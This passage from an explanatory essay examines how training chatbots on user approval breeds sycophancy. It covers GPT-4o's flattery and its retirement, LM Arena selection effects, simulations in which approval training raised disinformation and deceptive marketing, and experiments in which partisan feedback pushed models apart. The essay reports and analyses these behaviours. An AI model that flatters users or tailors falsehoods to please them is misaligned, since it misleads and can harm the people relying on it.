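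This weakens the case that slow feedback protects users. On a feed, return visits can expose content that wins clicks but disappoints people, but with HH, return visits went up. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. A longer test might have shown users tiring of the praise, as Facebook's users eventually tired of a feed with fewer quality filters. However, people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in both 2024 and 2025, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*. These jumps don't suggest that flattery drives people away, but they are only weak evidence that it keeps them for years, because ChatGPT was growing for other reasons too.

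Frequent visits also don't mean that someone is doing well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. Whatever the reason, a company that judges its product by return visits would count these heavy users as successes.

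Some users mocked GPT-4o's flattery, while others became so attached to the model that they protested when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. OpenAI quickly restored it for paying subscribers, then retired it in February 2026. By then, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026) and possibly hundreds of thousands according to Mint. That share probably understates its appeal, because only subscribers could use it and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against its removal or related changes.

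OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because of low use. People briefed on the decision said the company had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. Lawsuits are another form of slow feedback. They can reach a company even when the people harmed keep using the product, but they come long after the harm, and only if someone connects it to the chatbot.

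### Votes from strangers

GPT-4o also did well with people who did not know which model they were rating. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI entered an anonymous version on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). According to the article that Low reposted, versions trained heavily on user signals had shown little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but the anonymous one did far better on the site than expected. In a December 2025 memo, Altman asked staff to make "better use of user signals" and gave the top place on LM Arena as an example of the intended result.

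The gap between the votes and the internal tests doesn't prove that the model exploited anyone. People may prefer an answer because it is clearer or better suited to an everyday question, which a science test wouldn't measure. But we can't tell those improvements from flattery by looking at the votes alone. The model knew nothing about visitors beyond their messages, so whatever won the votes probably appealed to many people.

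Companies can also do well on the site by privately testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies did this, and that Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but publishing only the highest score inflates the result. If 27 variants were equally good and chance moved each one's score by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

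That kind of selection misleads people who read the leaderboard, even if it doesn't mislead any voters. If the variants differ in style, picking the best of 27 also applies nearly 5 bits of selection for whatever style voters like. A company that then trains its next models on the votes adds much more selection of the same kind.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained models to compete for an audience's choices. Besides the increases in deceptive marketing and election disinformation described earlier, they found that a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. A relative increase that large can start from a small base, so it is better evidence of the direction of the change than of how common false posts became.

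The simulations used language models as audiences, which limits what we can learn from the results about real markets. A simulated customer chooses after reading a sales pitch, but never receives the product or compares experiences with other customers. HH's users could do both, and they were comparing experiences within a weekend. The simulations therefore resemble OpenAI's A/B test more than its public launch. They are good evidence that training for immediate approval can reward falsehood, but we can learn little from them about how long a seller could get away with it.

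### When the audience chooses the model

What a model learns from its users also affects who keeps using it. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this kind of feedback loop in recommenders. They learn mostly from quick reactions, which are easier to predict than considered judgments, and what they show people shapes the next reactions. She cites an experiment in which a website ranked unfamiliar songs by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. The same songs became hits in some groups of visitors but not in others, and quality poorly predicted which ones succeeded.

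*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop of this kind for chatbots. It draws on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. In that experiment, 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred. If each company trains mainly on feedback from its own users, the models could drift apart and attract still more one-sided audiences.

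To test the training step, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of each of three models. They trained one copy on simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other on the reverse. They asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies chose different answers on 12.1% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of these differences could be random variation in training, but in all five runs with each model, the average difference went in the direction of the feedback.

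A second experiment, on an even smaller Qwen model, mixed in feedback from the whole population:

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions the two copies answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Pooling feedback therefore seems to limit the drift, although the researchers ran each condition only once. The feedback was synthetic, and they chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, not an estimate of how divided real users are. With less intensive training, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B differed on fewer than 4% of questions.

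How well averaging over users protects them depends on which users are included. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people who all learn from one AI can converge on a shared mistake. Törnberg and colleagues' results suggest that separate AIs could lead separate groups to different mistakes. The same could happen with flattery. If OpenAI had kept training GPT-4o on the people who still chose it from the menu in 2026, most of its feedback would have come from users who missed its warmth, and almost none from those who had found it absurd.

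Pooling also works less well if the model can tell its users apart, as the simulated therapy chatbot could. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on 3–4%. They tried each model only once, so the difference between the models could partly be due to chance.

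After the April update, OpenAI offered more personalization as part of the remedy, because no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Letting people control the chatbot's manner could help those who dislike praise. But a chatbot that also learns from each user's reactions is closer to a recommender, and its flattery could be harder to notice than HH's. People recognized HH's flattery partly because so many of them were getting it at once. If each chatbot learned its own way to please its user, a user would find nobody else with quite the same complaint.
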